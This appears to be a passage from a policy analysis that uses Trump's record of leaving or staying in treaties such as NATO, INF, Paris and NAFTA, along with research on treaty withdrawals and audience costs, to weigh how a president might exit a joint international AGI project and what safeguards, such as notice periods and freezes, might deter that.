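Trump then turned to pressure that did not require leaving. In late April the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, said that Iran had humiliated the United States in peace talks. Trump put US troop levels in Germany under review, and about a week later the Pentagon announced a plan to withdraw some of the troops (OPB's *Fallout from the Iran war may include a NATO where the U.S* (2026)). By the end of June, the Council on Foreign Relations' *In Ankara, Europe Faces an Accelerating U.S. Decoupling From NATO* described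 an accelerating American retreat from European security.

The tone improved in the autumn. Senior officials told Raufoglu at the start of October that Washington had "no plans" to abandon its NATO allies, but the American ambassador to NATO had warned that the United States would re-evaluate its relations with members that refused to let its forces use bases or airspace. In mid-November, The Straits Times' *Pentagon eyes smaller troop cuts across Europe in reversal* (2026) reported that the United States was now likely to cut about 5,000 of its roughly 80,000 troops in Europe, rather than the 25,000 that allies had feared.

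Rutte visited Trump in Florida on 25 November. In their joint statement, Trump praised the "record setting achievements" of the United States and NATO and did not threaten to leave the alliance (Trump, 2026, *A JOINT STATEMENT MADE BY PRESIDENT DONALD J. TRUMP AND SECRETARY GENERAL*). The two sides still disagreed about Russia's war in Ukraine. NATO's version of the statement urged Russia not to widen the war, whereas Trump's urged both Russia and Ukraine not to do so (King, 2026, *Trump Adds Two Words That Change Meaning of NATO Statement*). Secretary of State Marco Rubio was due in Brussels on 2 December to face allies' questions about Ukraine and the troop cuts (The News International, 2026, *Rubio to stand in front of NATO amid Ukraine- Russia concerns*).

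In early December 2026 the United States was still a member of NATO, and Trump had not given notice.

### Why he left some agreements and kept others

The table compares the cases on the factors that might explain the results.

| Agreement | Law against leaving? | Quick losses for Americans? | What others offered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF Treaty | No | Very small | Russia offered to display its missile | Left |
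| Paris Agreement | No | Very small | No new terms | Left twice |
| Iran deal | No | Some lost exports | Europeans discussed stricter terms | Left |
| 66 agreements and bodies | No general ban | Small in most cases | No general offer | Ordered exit |
| NAFTA | No | Large | New terms | Stayed until a new agreement replaced it |
| Universal Postal Union | No | Moderate | New terms | Stayed |
| NATO in 2026 | Yes | Uncertain | More defence spending | Still a member |

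Section 1250A, the statute that requires Congress to approve an exit from NATO, may well have made leaving less attractive to Trump by adding a legal fight, but it cannot explain why he kept other agreements. Allied officials considered an exit unlikely because of this requirement, according to *NATO Worries Trump Will Weaken Alliance as US Threatens Exit* (Palasciano, Timu and Milligan, 2026). Their belief is not evidence of what held him back. He had also threatened the alliance in 2018, when no statute forbade him to leave, and he stayed then too. In 2020 he disregarded a statute when he left the Open Skies Treaty.

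**Markets.** Fear of economic loss fits the decision to stay in NAFTA best and the decision to stay in the postal union fairly well. It is harder to apply to NATO. Leaving NATO might hurt American arms sales and unsettle investors, but no group of exporters stood to lose its market immediately.

Some Republican senators have defended NATO, which restrained Trump because he needed their votes for other business. That restraint may be weakening. *The Senate's NATO Backstop Is About to Lose Its Biggest Champions* (Ahmadi, 2026) reports that the leaders of the Senate's NATO group, Republican Thom Tillis and Democrat Jeanne Shaheen, are both retiring. Democrats will control both houses from January 2027, so a majority may still oppose an exit. But a president may find it easier to ignore opposition from the other party.

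**Military dependence.** The United States uses European bases for operations well beyond Europe, and the ambassador's warning about bases and airspace suggests that Washington values them. Yet Trump threatened to leave partly because the allies refused to help with a war. The allies depend on the United States even more than it depends on them, which gave them a strong reason to meet his demands.

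The threats also worked. Allies had largely accepted Trump's demands for higher defence spending at their 2025 summit, and he went to the 2026 summit in Ankara to hold them to that commitment (WTOP News' *Trump won big spending promises from NATO last year* (2026)). The people who told The Straits Times about the smaller troop cut attributed it to that spending. A president who can win concessions by threatening to leave, and can withdraw troops while staying, has less reason to leave.

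Seven cases are too few to separate these explanations, especially since several of the explanations applied to NATO at once. The clearest pattern is that Trump left when Americans faced few immediate losses, and stayed when they faced larger ones or when other governments gave him something. The cases also leave out agreements that presidents never threatened to leave because the losses would so obviously have been large. Deterrence may have been strongest for those agreements, but we can't observe it because no threat was made.

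### What the counts of withdrawals show

Leaving a treaty is normal but infrequent. The legal scholar Laurence Helfer counted 1,547 withdrawals from multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2004, or about 26 a year worldwide (reported in Couveinhes Matsumoto, *La dénonciation des traités*, 2022). *Principled and Pragmatic Exit* draws on the United Nations archive of registered treaties and identifies more than 4,800 withdrawals between 1919 and 2019.

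The totals depend heavily on the period and on what counts as an exit. Under a narrower definition, states unilaterally left multilateral treaties only 572 times between 1945 and 2010 and ratified them 74,255 times, or about one exit for every 130 ratifications.

*Principled and Pragmatic Exit* also finds that states leave economic, labour and environmental treaties more often than security agreements. This is mildly encouraging for an AGI project, which would resemble a security agreement in many ways. But a count of exits doesn't show whether states stay in security agreements because leaving is costly, because they still want what the agreements provide, or because they sign only the ones they expect to keep.

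Canada and Sweden are among the countries most likely to leave treaties, even relative to the number they have joined, though neither has a reputation for breaking its word. Many exits are routine, such as when a government replaces an old labour convention with a newer one. The averages are therefore weak evidence of how other countries would react if the United States left a project of great military importance.

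Research on international organisations is somewhat closer to the question, because an AGI project would also have staff, budgets and votes. Inken von Borzyskowski and Felicity Vabulas (2019), in *Hello, Goodbye*, examined 493 organisations and found about 200 withdrawals since 1945. States were more likely to leave when their preferences had moved away from those of other members and when other important members had already left; nationalism was not the main cause. An American exit might therefore encourage other members to leave, so the allies would need to agree in advance on how to continue.

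The United States left multilateral institutions 115 times between 1945 and 2020. An institution was more likely to survive the departure if the remaining members were powerful and willing to lead, or if it already had substantial resources and authority of its own. Eight allies would therefore have a better chance of continuing a joint AGI project without the United States if they had half the computers and a working copy of the model than if they had only a treaty.

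*When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?* finds that many regional powers leave international organisations hoping for something better and later return with little changed, having learned that an imperfect organisation is better than none. The United States has likewise left UNESCO twice and returned both times, although Trump has since ordered a third exit. AGI may be different, because UNESCO is much the same when a country returns, while a president who leaves an AGI project for two years might have no need to return.

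### Reputation and voters

A president might hesitate to leave an agreement if other governments would then refuse to sign new ones. The best evidence comes from military alliances. In *The Costs of Reneging*, Douglas Gibler (2008) found that leaders who had violated their alliances were less likely to form new ones afterwards than leaders who had honoured them.

Gibler's study is observational, so other differences between leaders may explain part of the result. His finding also concerns the reputations of leaders, not only of countries. If other governments blame the president personally, a successor can partly repair the damage, as Biden tried to do by rejoining the Paris Agreement. But a president near the end of a final term then has little reason to protect their own reputation.

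Researchers have tested voters' reactions more directly by giving randomly chosen groups different versions of the same story. In *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, Michael Tomz (2007) asked more than 1,100 Americans about a foreign country that invaded its neighbour. In one version the president stayed out from the start, and in another the president threatened to use force and then did nothing. The invasion had the same outcome in both, but disapproval of the president was about 16 percentage points higher after the empty threat.

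Voters therefore seem to dislike inconsistency. But Tomz's respondents were asked about a threat against an enemy rather than a promise to allies, and they did not hear the president explain the decision. In *Promises or Policies?* (2014), Stephen Chaudoin studied a trade agreement and found a weaker effect. The broken agreement mattered mostly to people without firm views on trade, while those with firm views judged mainly the policy itself.

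This suggests that a president's own supporters would be the hardest to turn against an exit from an AGI project, because they would probably approve of American control. Many other voters have no settled opinion on how to govern AGI, and a broken promise might influence them more. Neither experiment tested a case where the president could offer voters enormous wealth or security in return. Trump left the INF Treaty, the Paris Agreement and the Iran deal in his first term, and voters re-elected him in 2024. They had many other reasons for their choice, but the exits evidently did not end his career.

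### How much of the record applies to AGI

In every case above, the president had fairly little to gain by leaving. Leaving the INF Treaty allowed the United States to build a type of ground-launched missile, but missiles on ships and aircraft could already do part of the same job. The exits of January 2026 saved some money. Sole control of AGI could be worth far more, so a penalty that has deterred presidents before might not stop one from leaving a joint AGI project.

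The record probably applies best to the early years of a project, when the gains from leaving would be uncertain because nobody would know whether the project will succeed. The losses, as with NAFTA, could be quick and visible. Founders could increase them by placing contracts and data centres in many states, so that leaving would threaten jobs in districts held by the president's own party. This protection would weaken as the system neared completion.

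The cases also suggest that a president would be more likely to threaten to leave than to do it. Suppose again that the project is worth 100, with 52 going to the United States and 48 to the allies. If the United States left, it would have 50 and the allies would have 20. A president who cared only about these values would stay. But the allies would lose 28 if they expected the president to stay and were wrong, so they might give up a great deal to avoid this, including some of their votes. The project would then continue without the check on the president that it was supposed to provide.

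Higher defence spending was a concession that left NATO's rules intact, but giving up votes over AGI would change who controls the system. The founders could make it harder for allies to bargain those votes away by requiring every national legislature to approve any reduction in the allies' voting rights. A president could still threaten to leave, but ministers under pressure could not quickly give up the votes on their own.

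### What a notice period buys

International law limits how suddenly a state may leave. In *Exiting Custom*, Helfer lists duties to act in good faith and to give reasonable notice, and says a state remains responsible for violations it committed before its exit took effect. A fixed notice period is more useful than a general duty to give reasonable notice, because nobody has to argue about what is reasonable.

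A notice period can delay withdrawal until a new president takes office. If a president is equally likely to give notice at any point in a four-year term, a six-month period will run past the end of the term in one case out of eight, a one-year period in one out of four, and a two-year period in half. Only a four-year period would always reach the next inauguration, and even then the same president might have won re-election.

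Presidents can also choose when to give notice. The combined delay in the Paris Agreement nearly outlasted Trump's first term, but when he gave notice in the first days of his second, the one-year notice period took up only about a quarter of the term. The founders of an AGI project should therefore plan for a president to give notice on the first day in office.

A notice period also leaves time to bargain, as it did with the postal union, and time for lawsuits. Allies might benefit most from using it to prepare. One year could be enough to move copies of the model and redirect chip deliveries, but not to replace the American part of the project, since Anton Leicht's plan for a rival system would take four years. If the allies had given up their own programmes to join, one year's notice would leave them exposed for about three years after the US left.

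The INF case shows how a notice period can fail even when a president observes it. The United States suspended its obligations on the day it gave notice, which freed it from the missile ban for the whole six months. The Pentagon announced in March that it would test a new cruise missile in August, and it did so sixteen days after the treaty ended. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Withdraws from INF Treaty; Missile Tests to Begin This Month* (2019) reported the plan at the start of August. The notice period may have delayed the test, but preparations continued throughout.

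In an AGI project, preparation might be all a president needed. Engineers could spend a year building data centres, hiring the project's staff and copying its methods before the exit took effect. A notice period is too short if the departing country can use it to finish the system, and it is of very little use if the weights are already readable on American chips.

The agreement could make notice of withdrawal trigger a freeze. From that day, nobody could start a new training run or deploy a new model at the departing country's sites, and its officials would lose access to unreleased results. Inspectors would stay until the withdrawal took effect. A president who gave notice would therefore give up a year of progress while the other members could keep working at their own sites. The freeze would also discourage presidents from giving notice merely to bargain, because the losses would begin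 before any talks. But it would make quietly ignoring the agreement more attractive than leaving it, unless inspectors could trigger the same freeze when they found a serious violation.
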